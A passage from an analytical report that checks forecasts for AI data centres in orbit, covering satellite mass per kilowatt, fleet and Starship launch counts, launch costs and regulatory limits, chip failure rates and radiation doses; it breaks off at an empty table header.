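A satellite built with station hardware would weigh more than BCG's two tonnes. A radiator based on the NASA tests would fit within that limit, but would take up more than half of the mass.

The radiators' low share of cost is easier to accept than their low mass. AI chips cost far more than most other parts of a satellite, so even if Forethought's conservative radiator cost twice as much as it expects, radiators would still be less than a tenth of the total (author's calculation). In a much worse case that Forethought also considers, engineers can't improve on the station's design. That would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, compared with about $3 billion for cooling on Earth.

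BCG and Forethought could therefore both be right. An immature technology can delay a project for years and still be cheap once it works. The evidence favours Forethought on whether a satellite can be cooled, and the more cautious analysts on how much the radiator will weigh in the first few generations.

Using the back of the solar array as a radiator wouldn't help much, because the array already has to lose the heat from most of the sunlight that it doesn't convert. Pan adds that moving heat from the chips to the far ends of such a large structure would take thicker, heavier panels. Spreading the chips across the radiator wouldn't help much either. The heat would have less far to travel, but each chip would need its own radiation shield, and the fast links between chips would be much harder to build.

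### Starmind and Kyber Galaxy

Starmind is SpaceX's name for its computing satellites, and AI1 is the design for which it has given figures. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, AI1 would weigh 1.7 tonnes if the figure refers to average power and 2.1 tonnes if it refers to peak power. If it refers to peak power, AI1 would weigh about 18 kg per kilowatt of average power instead of 14 (author's calculations), which would be close to BCG's 20.

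On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer designed with SpaceX for these satellites. It is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera central processors, rebuilt for orbit. NVIDIA expects it to run inference for users on Earth and to analyse images and other data from satellites. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives 2027 as the launch date, with SpaceX's Starship carrying the satellites.

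Kyber Galaxy differs from the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack used on Earth mainly in size. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* describes it as one-third the size and weight, but GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) says that is still a target. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*, puts the weight at roughly half a tonne. He also reports that the design has no cables, uses materials that don't give off gas in a vacuum, and can recover when a cosmic ray disrupts a chip.

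If Kyber Galaxy's half a tonne is a third of the original mass, the rack on Earth weighs about 1.5 tonnes. A GB300 rack, which also has 72 GPUs, draws 140 kilowatts. At that power, the computer alone would weigh nearly 11 kg per kilowatt, close to Pan's figure of 10 tonnes per megawatt. Kyber Galaxy would reduce that to about 3.6 kg per kilowatt (author's calculations). An unmodified rack alone would account for most of AI1's mass.

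AI1, as SpaceX has described it, may not have enough power for Kyber Galaxy. If the computer also draws 140 kilowatts, it needs more than the satellite's average of 120, and Rubin chips may well draw more than the previous generation. SpaceX would then have to run the computer below full power or build a larger satellite.

### Mass per kilowatt

Estimates of the whole satellite's mass differ by a factor of about five, even without counting Starcloud-1.

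| Source | kg per kW | Mass at 100 kW | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | About 10 | 1.0 tonne | His figure for future satellites |
| SpaceX, AI1 | About 14 | 1.4 tonnes | Company design figure |
| BCG | About 20 | 2.0 tonnes | Satellite in the white paper |
| Nishball and colleagues | About 33 | 3.3 tonnes | Inferred from the launch bill |
| Forethought, slow scenario | About 41 | 4.1 tonnes | Inferred from the number of launches |
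| Turyshev | 34–59 | 3.4–5.9 tonnes | Calculated from the parts |
| Starcloud-1 | About 86 | 8.6 tonnes | In orbit, scaled up |

Nishball and colleagues estimate that launching a 30.5-kilowatt satellite would cost $1.6 million at today's prices of $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram. The middle of that price range implies a mass of one tonne, or 33 kg per kilowatt, and the full range implies 29 to 37. Their satellite is small, so parts that every satellite needs, such as thrusters and radios, probably add more mass per kilowatt than they would on a larger one.

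In Forethought's slow scenario, 1,095 Starship launches put about 4 gigawatts into orbit. If each rocket carries 150 tonnes, the satellites would weigh 41 kg per kilowatt. Forethought's radiator figures give a similar result. A radiator that radiates 175 watts per kilogram weighs 5.7 kg per kilowatt. Forethought says this is 13% of the system's mass, which implies a total of about 44 kg per kilowatt. With its better radiator, which makes up 8% of the mass, the total would be 35 kg.

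Turyshev's estimate is the most useful for seeing where the weight comes from, because it lists each part. Solar panels account for 16.9 kg per kilowatt and radiators for 12.5, a total of 29.4 kg before the computers, structure, thrusters or radios. These figures include 25% more power than the chips use, to cover pumps, communications and losses. For a group of 100-kilowatt satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit, the remaining parts add about 20 kg per kilowatt, for a total of 49.

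BCG's two-tonne satellite looks too light by comparison, and its mass is hard to reconcile with the size of BCG's own radiator. At Forethought's 3.6 kg per square metre, 400 square metres of radiator would weigh 1.4 tonnes. A new solar array like Starlink V3's would add 1.1 tonnes, for a total of 2.5 tonnes without any computers. If BCG reached 400 square metres by counting both faces of a 200-square-metre panel, the total falls to 1.8 tonnes, which leaves 200 kg for everything else (author's calculations).

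SpaceX's 14 kg per kilowatt is possible in theory, but only if nearly every part is as light as the most optimistic estimates. For each kilowatt, Forethought's stripped-down array weighs 5.3 kg when new, its better radiator 2.8 kg, and Kyber Galaxy about 3.6 kg. Together these three parts, none of which has flown, weigh 11.7 kg, leaving a little over 2 kg for the structure, thrusters, lasers and shielding. If the array has to provide full power after five years, it weighs 8.4 kg and the three parts alone weigh 14.8 kg (author's calculations).

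For a first generation of satellites, 30 to 50 kg per kilowatt is better supported than BCG's 20, although SpaceX has built thousands of satellites and may well do better than outside analysts expect. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt of compute would weigh 40,000 tonnes instead of 20,000, and launching it at BCG's price would cost about $60 billion instead of $30 billion (author's calculation).

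## How many satellites and launches the forecast needs

BCG's forecast is in dollars, so it has to be converted into satellites before it can be compared with launch and manufacturing capacity. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI capacity can support $12 billion to $13 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, BCG's $240 billion to $320 billion would require 18 to 27 gigawatts in orbit by 2040. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, the low end of the range in BCG's white paper, the fleet would need 185,000 to 267,000 satellites (author's calculations), compared with about 11,000 in Starlink's.

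### Why the fleet could be larger or smaller

The revenue per gigawatt is the least certain number in this conversion, because it reflects today's contracts and nobody knows what a gigawatt will earn in 2040. At today's rate, BCG's whole market of $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion would correspond to 162 to 200 gigawatts worldwide (author's calculation), which looks low. Nishball and colleagues estimate that data centre capacity outside China could reach as much as 338 gigawatts by 2030 if demand is very strong. Wood Mackenzie's base case has 395 gigawatts of new data centres on Earth by 2040.

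Some of that capacity will do work other than AI. But if the world had 400 gigawatts of AI computing in 2040 and BCG's dollar figures were still right, each gigawatt would earn only $5 billion to $6 billion. The forecast would then require 40 to 60 gigawatts in orbit, or 400,000 to 600,000 satellites. On the other hand, if BCG's market includes what people pay for AI services as well as for the chips, a gigawatt might earn $25 billion, and 96,000 to 128,000 satellites would be enough (author's calculations).

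BCG wrote of "tens of thousands" of satellites. At 100 kilowatts each, even 99,000 satellites would supply just under 10 gigawatts, about half of what the low end of BCG's revenue range requires. Larger satellites would close part of the gap, as would higher prices, because an operator that charged 1.5 times the price on Earth would need a third less computing to earn the same revenue. With both 150-kilowatt satellites and the 1.5x price, the fleet would shrink to between 82,000 and 119,000 (author's calculation), so "tens of thousands" fits only the low end of a favourable case. BCG may have meant a first large deployment rather than the 2040 fleet.

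### From satellites to launches

At BCG's 20 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt of compute weighs 20,000 tonnes. Starship is the rocket SpaceX is developing to carry much heavier loads than its Falcon 9, and Forethought expects it to lift 150 tonnes when SpaceX recovers and reuses the whole vehicle. A gigawatt would then take about 133 launches. The table starts from those assumptions and changes one at a time. Its last column assumes that operators replace every satellite after five years.

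| Assumption | Gigawatts | Satellites | Launches for the fleet | Launches a year to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 100 kW, 20 kg per kW, same price as on Earth | 18–27 | 185,000–267,000 | 2,500–3,600 | 490–710 |
| 150 kW satellites | 18–27 | 123,000–178,000 | 2,500–3,600 | 490–710 |
| Price 1.5x that on Earth | 12–18 | 123,000–178,000 | 1,600–2,400 | 330–470 |
| Half the mass, 10 kg per kW | 18–27 | 185,000–267,000 | 1,200–1,800 | 250–360 |
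| Twice the mass, 40 kg per kW | 18–27 | 185,000–267,000 | 4,900–7,100 | 980–1,420 |
| 100 tonnes per Starship | 18–27 | 185,000–267,000 | 3,700–5,300 | 740–1,070 |

*(Author's calculations, assuming that every satellite works for its full five years.)*

The fourth row uses Musk's figure for future satellites, and the fifth is closer to independent estimates for a first generation. The last row uses the payload given in Tunguz's *spacex s1 analysis*, an investor's summary of the S-1, which SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public. Even 100 tonnes may be too high, because a rocket heading for a near-polar dawn-dusk orbit gets no help from the Earth's eastward spin and carries less than it could to an ordinary low orbit.

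The forecast needs about 160 to 240 launches a year if the favourable assumptions (the higher price and half the mass) are combined, and about 1,500 to 2,100 if the unfavourable ones are (author's calculations).

Because a satellite lasts about five years, nearly all the satellites earning revenue in 2040 would go up after 2035. A slow start in the early 2030s would therefore have little effect on the forecast, as long as Starship was flying once or twice a day for this purpose in the second half of the decade. In the starting case, those flights would carry 74,000 to 107,000 tonnes a year. All the world's rockets now launch about 3,000 tonnes a year, according to Eka's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (2026), a venture fund's notes on the filing. The fleet would need roughly 25 to 36 times that (author's calculation).

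### How many launches regulators have cleared

SpaceX can't launch that often today, even if the rocket were ready. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the environmental effects of American launches before licensing them. The FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site* lists up to 25 launches a year from Starbase, SpaceX's site in Texas. Its *SpaceX SSH LC 39A Final EIS ROD* covers up to 44 a year from pad 39A at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. SLC-37, another Florida pad, brings the total to 146, according to *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A* (2026), a report by the news site NASASpaceflight. Forethought puts the total at 145. These figures are upper limits, and SpaceX has launched Starship only four times so far this year, all from Texas.

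At BCG's mass per kilowatt, 145 launches would carry about 1.1 gigawatts a year. Forethought gets only about 0.5 because the satellites in its slow scenario weigh about twice as much per kilowatt. Each flight therefore carries 3.7 megawatts instead of 7.5 (author's calculations).

After five years of launches at the present ceiling, orbit would hold 5.4 gigawatts using BCG's estimate of satellite mass, or 2.7 using Forethought's. That capacity would earn about 3% or 1.5%, respectively, of the market BCG forecasts for 2040 (author's calculations). The forecast can't come true under the current limits unless satellites become much lighter or earn far more per gigawatt, or rockets other than Starship launch most of them.

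On 14 October 2026 the FAA announced a review of SpaceX's proposal to increase launches from Starbase to up to 100 a year, and up to 456 in a second phase. The second-phase launches would take place only from Monday to Friday, averaging nearly two a day at the maximum rate. The FAA is accepting public comments on what the review should cover until 7 December. If it approves both phases and the Florida limits stay the same, the total would rise to about 576 launches a year. Five years at that rate would put 22 gigawatts into orbit at BCG's mass per kilowatt, which is within the range its forecast requires, or 11 gigawatts at twice that mass (author's calculations).

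SpaceX also plans a new spaceport near Pecan Island, Louisiana, which would cost $100 billion and could handle more than 10,000 launches a year (Szondy, 2026, *SpaceX to build world's largest spaceport in Louisiana*). It would have 10 launch and landing complexes, and construction would start in 2027 (Aviation Week, *SpaceX Unveils 10-Pad Spaceport In Louisiana For Starship*). At 10,000 launches a year, each complex would launch a rocket nearly three times a day. BCG's forecast would require far fewer launches, 500 to 700 a year, or about one a week from each complex (author's calculations).

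Computing satellites would have to share these launches with other payloads. SpaceX wants 100,000 of its Starlink V3 communications satellites, and has so far launched them 26 at a time. At that rate they would need about 3,800 flights, more than BCG's whole fleet would need in the starting case. With a full load of 150 tonnes, Starship could carry almost 90 at once, and they would need about 1,100 flights (author's calculations). NASA's Moon missions will also take up flights, because each landing needs several extra launches to refuel the lander in orbit.

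Regulators will probably have raised the limits by the late 2030s. Forethought thinks the limits probably won't block orbital data centres, and cites two 2025 executive orders directing agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews of launches. It also warns that a later administration could be less friendly, and that a large increase could provoke new opposition. The increase it considers is at least 35 times, enough to compete with construction on Earth. BCG's forecast needs three to five times the present limit in the starting case, and seven to ten times if the satellites weigh twice as much (author's calculation).

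### What a kilogram costs to launch

BCG's launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram matches Forethought's estimate for today, but outside customers seem to pay more. Tunguz puts the price of a Falcon 9 launch at $67 million. At that price, the rocket would have to carry about 45 tonnes, roughly twice what it can lift, to reach $1,500 per kilogram. *Orbital AI Infrastructure*, an article by the market research firm Space Insider, estimates that launching 1,000 GPUs with 16 tonnes of hardware on Falcon 9 would cost $74,000 per GPU, or about $4,600 per kilogram (author's calculations).

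The $1,500 figure is therefore probably closer to SpaceX's own cost of flying a full rocket than to the price it charges others. A company buying Falcon 9 flights at Space Insider's figure would pay more than $90 billion to launch a gigawatt of BCG's satellites, instead of $30 billion (author's calculation).

Reuse lowers the cost because a rocket that flies many times spreads the expense of building it over many payloads. Starship has two stages. The booster, called Super Heavy, lifts the vehicle off the ground, and the upper stage, called Ship, continues to orbit. Forethought assumes that a booster costs $60 million to build and a Ship $30 million. The cost per kilogram is then

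(*B*/*n* + *S*/*m* + *F*) ÷ *M*

where *B* and *S* are the costs of building the booster and the Ship, *n* and *m* are the number of flights each one makes, *F* is the cost of preparing and operating one flight, and *M* is the payload in kilograms. With ten flights for each stage, $5 million for operations and 150 tonnes of payload, a flight costs $6 million + $3 million + $5 million, or $14 million. That is $93 per kilogram.

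| Forethought's case | Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| Booster reused | 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| Both reused, early | 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| Both reused, like Falcon | 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |

The payload falls as SpaceX reuses more of the vehicle, because each stage has to keep some fuel for landing. Most of the savings from reuse come in the early flights. Going from one flight to ten cuts the cost by $382 per kilogram, while the next fifteen flights cut it by only $42. Forethought estimates a cost of $19 per kilogram at 100 flights per vehicle and a practical minimum of about $13, which covers propellant and ground operations.

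These are estimates of SpaceX's costs, and SpaceX would decide how much of the saving to pass on to customers. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only company that can launch heavy payloads cheaply for several years once full reuse works. Nishball and colleagues say SpaceX envisions about $250 per kilogram for Starship, well above Forethought's estimates for full reuse. SpaceX could launch its own computing satellites at cost and charge its rivals more.

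Starship could reach the roughly $500 per kilogram in BCG's realistic scenario without full reuse. By Forethought's figures, it would cost slightly less than that even if SpaceX threw away the whole rocket after each flight, provided it carried 200 tonnes. In its two orbital flights so far, Starship has carried about 44 tonnes. With that payload, a flight would cost nearly $2,200 per kilogram with no reuse, more than Falcon 9, and about $320 with ten uses of each stage (author's calculations). The present version may be able to carry more, but SpaceX hasn't yet shown that it can.

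Forethought's table also omits the cost of new launch sites. If its cost were spread over 20 years, a $100 billion spaceport would add only about $3 per kilogram at 10,000 launches a year, but $33 at 1,000 launches a year (author's calculations, without interest).

Launching the whole fleet in the starting case would cost $550 billion to $800 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, or $34 billion to $50 billion at $93 per kilogram (author's calculation). Operators would have to pay the launch cost again every five years.

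### Where Starship stands

Starship has made 15 test flights. It first reached orbit on Flight 14, on 28 September 2026, as Wall (2026) reported in *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*. It lost one engine on the way up but still released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, its first working payload. Both stages came down in the sea.

On Flight 15, launched on 13 November, SpaceX tried to catch both stages in the air with two mechanical arms on the launch tower. A low-fuel alarm diverted the booster to the Gulf of Mexico. The Ship released another 26 satellites, and the tower caught it when it returned the next day. Jewett (2026), in *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*, called the catch a major milestone. SpaceX has scheduled the next flight for 16 December at the earliest.

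The catch matters because only the Ship has to survive a return from orbital speed, but reuse also requires flying the recovered vehicle again. In *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, Wall (2026) points out that SpaceX hasn't yet shown it can refly either stage quickly. It has flown two older-model boosters a second time, both in 2025, after gaps of about four and seven months. It has launched four boosters of the current version but caught none, and it has never flown a Ship twice.

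The heat shield is probably the hardest part. On the way down, the underside of the Ship heats to more than 1,400°C, and Musk has called a reusable shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship, according to Forethought. If engineers have to replace many tiles after every flight, the Ship could still be reused, but it would cost more and fly less often. The Ship from Flight 15 is the first that SpaceX has recovered on land after an orbital flight, so its engineers can now examine the wear directly.

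How quickly a Ship can fly again matters less for BCG's forecast than how many times it can fly. SpaceX's fastest turnaround with a Falcon booster is nine days. If each Ship flew every nine days, 12 to 18 of them could make the starting case's 490 to 710 flights a year. But if each lasted only ten flights, SpaceX would have to build 50 to 70 new ones a year, and if it couldn't reuse them, it would have to build one or two a day (author's calculations). SpaceX has discussed an eventual goal of building about one a day. So although throwing away each Ship after one flight might be affordable at $228 per kilogram, BCG's forecast would need reuse to keep the number of new Ships manageable.

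Forethought's scenarios depend on reuse more than they appear to. Its slow scenario has 18 Starships each flying every six days, for 1,095 launches in a year. That is 61 flights per vehicle, more than twice the 25 that its cost table describes as "like Falcon" (author's calculation). Tunguz reports that one Falcon booster has been reused 34 times, but Forethought says about 15 reuses is typical. At 25 flights per vehicle, SpaceX would need about 44 Starships for the same launches instead of 18.

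SpaceX's forecasts of its launch rate have been poor. In November 2024 the general manager of Starbase hoped for as many as 25 Starship launches in 2025, but there were five. In August 2026 Musk said he expected at least one flight a day "probably a year from now", as Wall (2026) reported in *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*. SpaceX has launched Starship twice in the roughly four months since. BCG's forecast allows far more time, because it depends on the launch rate after 2035. Starship launches would have to grow by about 58% a year for 11 years to go from four this year to 600 in 2037. SpaceX increased Falcon 9 launches from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, according to Forethought, which is about 46% a year for five years (author's calculations).

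### Whether other rockets could do it

No other rocket flying today could carry a fleet of this size. Blue Origin's New Glenn lifts 45 tonnes, so a gigawatt of BCG's satellites would need about 440 launches (author's calculation). Forethought says Blue Origin has announced a version that would carry more than 70 tonnes, perhaps in 2027, but has shelved work on reusing the upper stage. In June 2026 Blue Origin was not flying New Glenn and promised to resume by the end of the year, according to a headline beside Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026).

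China's planned Long March 9 would match Starship's 150-tonne payload. Forethought expects it to first fly between 2030 and 2033, and says Europe, Japan and India have no comparable programme. It puts the closest competitors three to five years behind SpaceX. That delay would matter a lot for a 2030 forecast but matters less for a 2040 one, because a rocket that first flew in 2033 could still be launching large numbers of satellites after 2035. BCG's market is also global, so Chinese satellites on Chinese rockets would count towards it. Even so, if Starship fails to become routinely reusable, there is little reason to expect another rocket to replace it in time.

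### Building the satellites

To maintain the fleet in the starting case, factories would have to build 37,000 to 53,000 satellites a year, or 100 to 146 a day. SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, according to Forethought, so output would have to be 15 to 21 times that level. With 150-kilowatt satellites and the 1.5x price, it would have to be 7 to 10 times that level (author's calculations).

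Production is already growing. SpaceX flew its fiftieth Starlink mission of 2026 on 30 May, according to Spaceflight Now, and the next two missions carried 24 and 29 satellites. If the other missions carried similar numbers, SpaceX was launching satellites at a rate of 2,900 to 3,500 a year (author's calculation).

Those were mostly smaller satellites. The Starlink V3 is a better guide to a computing satellite, because it weighs about 1.7 tonnes and has a 50-kilowatt solar array. BCG's satellite would weigh only slightly more but would need at least twice the power. Forethought warns that going from one to the other isn't simple. A computing satellite has to remove much more heat and distribute power to densely packed chips, and nobody has a production line for space-rated data centre hardware. Forethought still doubts that production will be a major bottleneck, because companies have several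 years to prepare before launch becomes cheap enough.

That argument is reasonable for 2040. Going from 2,500 satellites in 2025 to 45,000 in 2037 would take growth of about 27% a year (author's calculation), much slower than Falcon 9's growth. Satellite factories also don't need unproven technology like a reusable heat shield. The chips inside the satellites may be harder to get than the satellites themselves.

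### SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts a year

SpaceX's plans are far larger than BCG's forecast. Nishball and colleagues quote a goal in SpaceX's S-1 "to launch 100 gigawatts of compute to space each year". BCG's entire 2040 fleet would have between a fifth and just over a quarter of the capacity SpaceX would launch in one year. The quoted sentence gives the timing only as "over time", while Eka's notes give the late 2020s as the target.

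According to Eka, the goal means putting about a million tonnes into orbit each year, more than 300 times what the world launches now. That works out to 10 kg per kilowatt, lighter than SpaceX's current AI1 design. Launching that much mass would take about 6,700 Starship launches a year at 150 tonnes each, or 10,000 at 100 tonnes (author's calculations). Musk has said SpaceX is aiming for 10,000 launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour.

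SpaceX's permission for a million satellites also limits the goal. If each satellite supplied 120 kilowatts, like AI1, SpaceX would have to launch 833,000 a year to meet the goal and would reach a million in about 14 months. It would need much larger satellites or permission for several million. BCG's fleet, if built from the same satellites, would use 15% to 22% of the million (author's calculations).

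## Chip failures, radiation and replacing satellites

The launch counts so far assume that every satellite works for its full five years, but some will fail early, and nearly all will lose some of their chips. On Earth, software moves a failed chip's job to a spare server and a technician swaps the part, so the failure costs the operator little more than the price of a new chip. No technician can reach a chip in orbit, so it stays dead, and its share of the solar array and radiator may go to waste. Forethought ranks chip failure and slow links between satellites as the hardest problems for computing in orbit.

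### What the failure figures count

Published failure rates range from 3% to 30%, but they measure different things over different periods. Computer Weekly reported BCG's figure as 30% "per constellation deployment", without giving a period. If 30% of satellites are lost over a five-year life, the yearly rate is about 7%. If 30% are lost each year, only 17% are left after five years (author's calculations). The five-year reading is more likely, because BCG's cost premium at that failure rate is only 1.8x, which would be hard to explain if losses were so heavy.

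According to Nishball and colleagues, 3% to 6% of the GPUs in a cluster on Earth have a failure each year that needs human attention. In orbit, all of those failures would be permanent.

Forethought's 9% a year is also a failure rate for chips. It comes from Meta's training of the large language model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Forethought reports 419 hardware failures in 54 days, but Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 419 as the number of unexpected interruptions to the job. About 78% of these had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, and some of the rest were software bugs. Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Forethought probably got its figure from those 220 faults, which come to 9.1% when divided by 16,384 chips and scaled from 54 days to a year (author's calculation).

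Interruptions can outnumber dead chips, though, because a restart can clear some faults and one bad machine can stop a job repeatedly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced 37 of the interruptions, all involving corrupted numbers, to seven servers.

The later job was also interrupted less often, 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, faults in GPUs and their memory come to about 3% of chips a year, a third of the Llama 3 figure. Including a category that mixes GPU and storage faults raises this to 5% (author's calculations). Meta credits part of the improvement to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", which would help less in orbit, because an operator would lose any chip it isolated.

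The 9% also excludes faults in the rest of the server. Network cards, power supplies, drives and similar parts caused 21 interruptions in the Llama 3 job, equivalent to about 7% of the servers a year (author's calculation). In orbit, any such fault that proved permanent could disable all eight GPUs in the server.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites failure rates at IBM that look much higher, at 2% to 5% a month, but they may count servers rather than chips. If each failure is of an eight-GPU server with one faulty chip, the rates come to 3% to 7.5% of chips a year (author's calculation).

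| Source | Failure rate | What it counts | Lost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 30% | Apparently satellites; no period given | 30%, if it covers five years |
| Nishball and colleagues | 3–6% a year | GPUs on Earth that need human attention | 14–27% |
| Forethought | 9% a year | GPU and memory faults in the Llama 3 job | 38% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 3–5% a year | Similar faults in a later Meta job | 14–23% |

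*(Five-year losses are the author's calculations, except Forethought's.)*

An annual failure rate of 3% to 9% seems fair for chips in orbit if orbit is no harder on them than a data centre, and newer evidence supports the lower half of that range. Orbit has no dust or humidity, but it exposes chips to radiation, and to temperature swings if the orbit passes through the Earth's shadow. Forethought says the true rate is unknown and could be much higher than its estimate.

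### Making up the loss

A fleet that loses 9% of its remaining chips each year has 91% of its original chips after one year, 83% after two and 62% after five. An operator can make up for the losses with spare chips on board or extra satellites.

Spare chips add little mass. To finish with full computing power, the satellite has to start with 60% more chips than it needs, because 62% of 160 is about 100. If spares didn't age while switched off, 47% more would be enough. Only the working chips draw power, so the solar array and radiator can stay the same size. At NVIDIA's target mass for Kyber Galaxy, 3.6 kg per kilowatt, 60% more chips would add 2.2 kg per kilowatt, about a tenth of the mass of BCG's satellite (author's calculations). The drawback is price, because the chips are the most expensive part.

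Nishball and colleagues assume 20% spares in orbit, compared with up to 5% on Earth. Those spares would last five years only if chips failed at 3.6% a year or less. At 6% a year they would run out in about three years, and at 9% in about two (author's calculations).

Extra satellites are heavier, but 25% more would be enough, even if each one ends its life with only 62% of its chips working. Such a satellite has had about 80% of its chips working on average, and in a fleet of mixed ages, new satellites offset the old ones. Turyshev's general formula is that if a fleet loses capacity at a steady rate *λ* over a life of *T* years, each unit of computing costs *λT* ÷ (1 − *e*^(−*λT*)) times as much as it would with no losses. For a five-year life, a rate of 10% a year raises the cost by 27%, and 20% a year raises it by 58%.

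| Chips lost a year | Working after five years | Extra chips, if the operator uses spares | Mass of those spares | Extra satellites instead | Mass of those satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 16% | 0.6 kg/kW | 8% | 1.6 kg/kW |
| 6% | 73% | 36% | 1.3 kg/kW | 16% | 3.3 kg/kW |
| 9% | 62% | 60% | 2.2 kg/kW | 25% | 5.1 kg/kW |

*(Author's calculations, with Kyber Galaxy's target mass for spares and BCG's 20 kg per kilowatt for satellites.)*

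The figures in the last column double if satellites weigh 40 kg per kilowatt. They fall by a quarter for a satellite like Starcloud-3, which weighs about three tons for 200 kilowatts, according to Johnston in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*. At 9% a year, renewing BCG's fleet would take roughly 610 to 890 launches a year instead of 490 to 710 (author's calculation).

Forethought accounts for the loss differently, by adding 38% to the cost of launch and of all hardware except the chips. That is more than a fleet of mixed ages needs. Forethought also includes the cost of an oversized solar array, although an array that faded to 66% of its original power could still run the 62% of chips left after five years. Forethought acknowledges that it hasn't modelled this overlap between chip failures and solar fading, so the cost it adds for failures is probably too high for a given failure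 rate.

### Losing a whole satellite

According to Computer Weekly's account of BCG's white paper, one failed GPU can mean the loss of a satellite. No operator could afford that design, because if each satellite carried 72 GPUs and 3% of GPUs failed each year, 89% of satellites would have at least one dead GPU within a year (author's calculation).

Satellites will therefore have to keep working when chips fail, which software already makes possible on the ground. Salpekar and colleagues split a training job on about 100,000 GPUs into groups, so that when one GPU fails, only its group stops. This raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. Working around failures is easier for inference because its requests are separate.

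If BCG's 30% refers to satellites, most of those failures must come from parts that the whole satellite shares, such as power, propulsion and cooling. According to Forethought, the systems that keep a spacecraft pointing the right way cause about 20% of spacecraft failures. Their weakest parts are usually reaction wheels, the motor-driven wheels that turn the craft. If the 10% failure rate behind BCG's 1.5x premium also refers to satellites, it means losing only about 2% of them a year (author's calculation).

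Averages like these also don't show the risk of many satellites failing at once. In Meta's later job, a bug in the drives' built-in software disabled a growing number of them, and a fleet of identical satellites would share any such bug. A geomagnetic storm in February 2022 brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, though they were still at 210 km, where the air is much thicker than at their working altitude.

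### Two kinds of radiation harm

Radiation damages a chip gradually and also disturbs it from moment to moment. The gradual damage comes from electric charge that builds up in the chip's insulating layers. Transistors start to leak current and switch at the wrong voltage, and eventually the chip fails. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads or krads (1,000 rads).

A single radiation particle can cause a momentary fault. It can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1, or crash the computer until it restarts. More rarely, it can trigger a latch-up, a short circuit that may destroy the chip unless something cuts the power quickly.

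Manufacturers can harden chips against both, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules this out for AI in orbit because hardened chips are expensive, slower and several generations behind. It also says Starlink uses hardened versions of two control chips, whereas Nishball and colleagues write that Starlink didn't need expensive hardened processors. According to both sources, the AI chips themselves will be ordinary ones.

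Metal shielding is therefore the main defence against accumulated radiation damage. Forethought's figures imply that 20 mm of aluminium around the electronics would add about 400 kg to a satellite carrying $9 million worth of chips (author's calculation).

### BCG's 30 to 50 days

Elbert and colleagues cite no test for their figure of 30 to 50 days before unprotected electronics can fail. Google ran the best published test of an AI chip, putting its Trillium TPU in a proton beam. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025, revised June 2026), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues expected a chip behind 10 mm of aluminium to receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over five years. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested, and the dose caused no permanent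 failures.

At 150 rad a year, a chip would take in only 12 to 21 rad in BCG's 30 to 50 days, about a hundredth of the dose that first affected Trillium's memory (author's calculation). Thinner shielding or a higher orbit narrows the margin a great deal:

| Orbit and shielding | Dose a year | Time to 2 krad | Time to 15 krad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's planned orbit, 10 mm of aluminium | 150 rad | 13 years | 100 years |
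| 600 km dawn-dusk orbit, 3.5 mm (Turyshev) | About 1,000 rad | 2 years | 15 years |
| 800 km, 10 mm (Forethought) | 1,000–2,000 rad | 1–2 years | 7.5–15 years |

*(Times are the author's calculations.)*

Trillium's memory could start to malfunction well before the satellite was five years old if it had 3.5 mm of aluminium shielding or orbited in the upper part of the altitude range the FCC approved for SpaceX. But even the radiation doses in those cases are far too low to explain failure within 50 days.

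Another possible explanation is that BCG mistook the time between errors for the time until the chip dies, although a chip that makes an occasional error can run for years. In Google's tests, Trillium made an undetected error once every 14 to 20 rad while running an AI model in the beam. In orbit at 150 rad a year, that would be one error every 35 to 49 days (author's calculation), almost exactly BCG's range. The match may be a coincidence.

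### Errors that nobody notices

Undetected errors are still a problem, and so are the errors that stop a job. The table converts Google's measurements into intervals in orbit.

| Event | Dose per event | Average interval at 150 rad a year |
|---|---|---|
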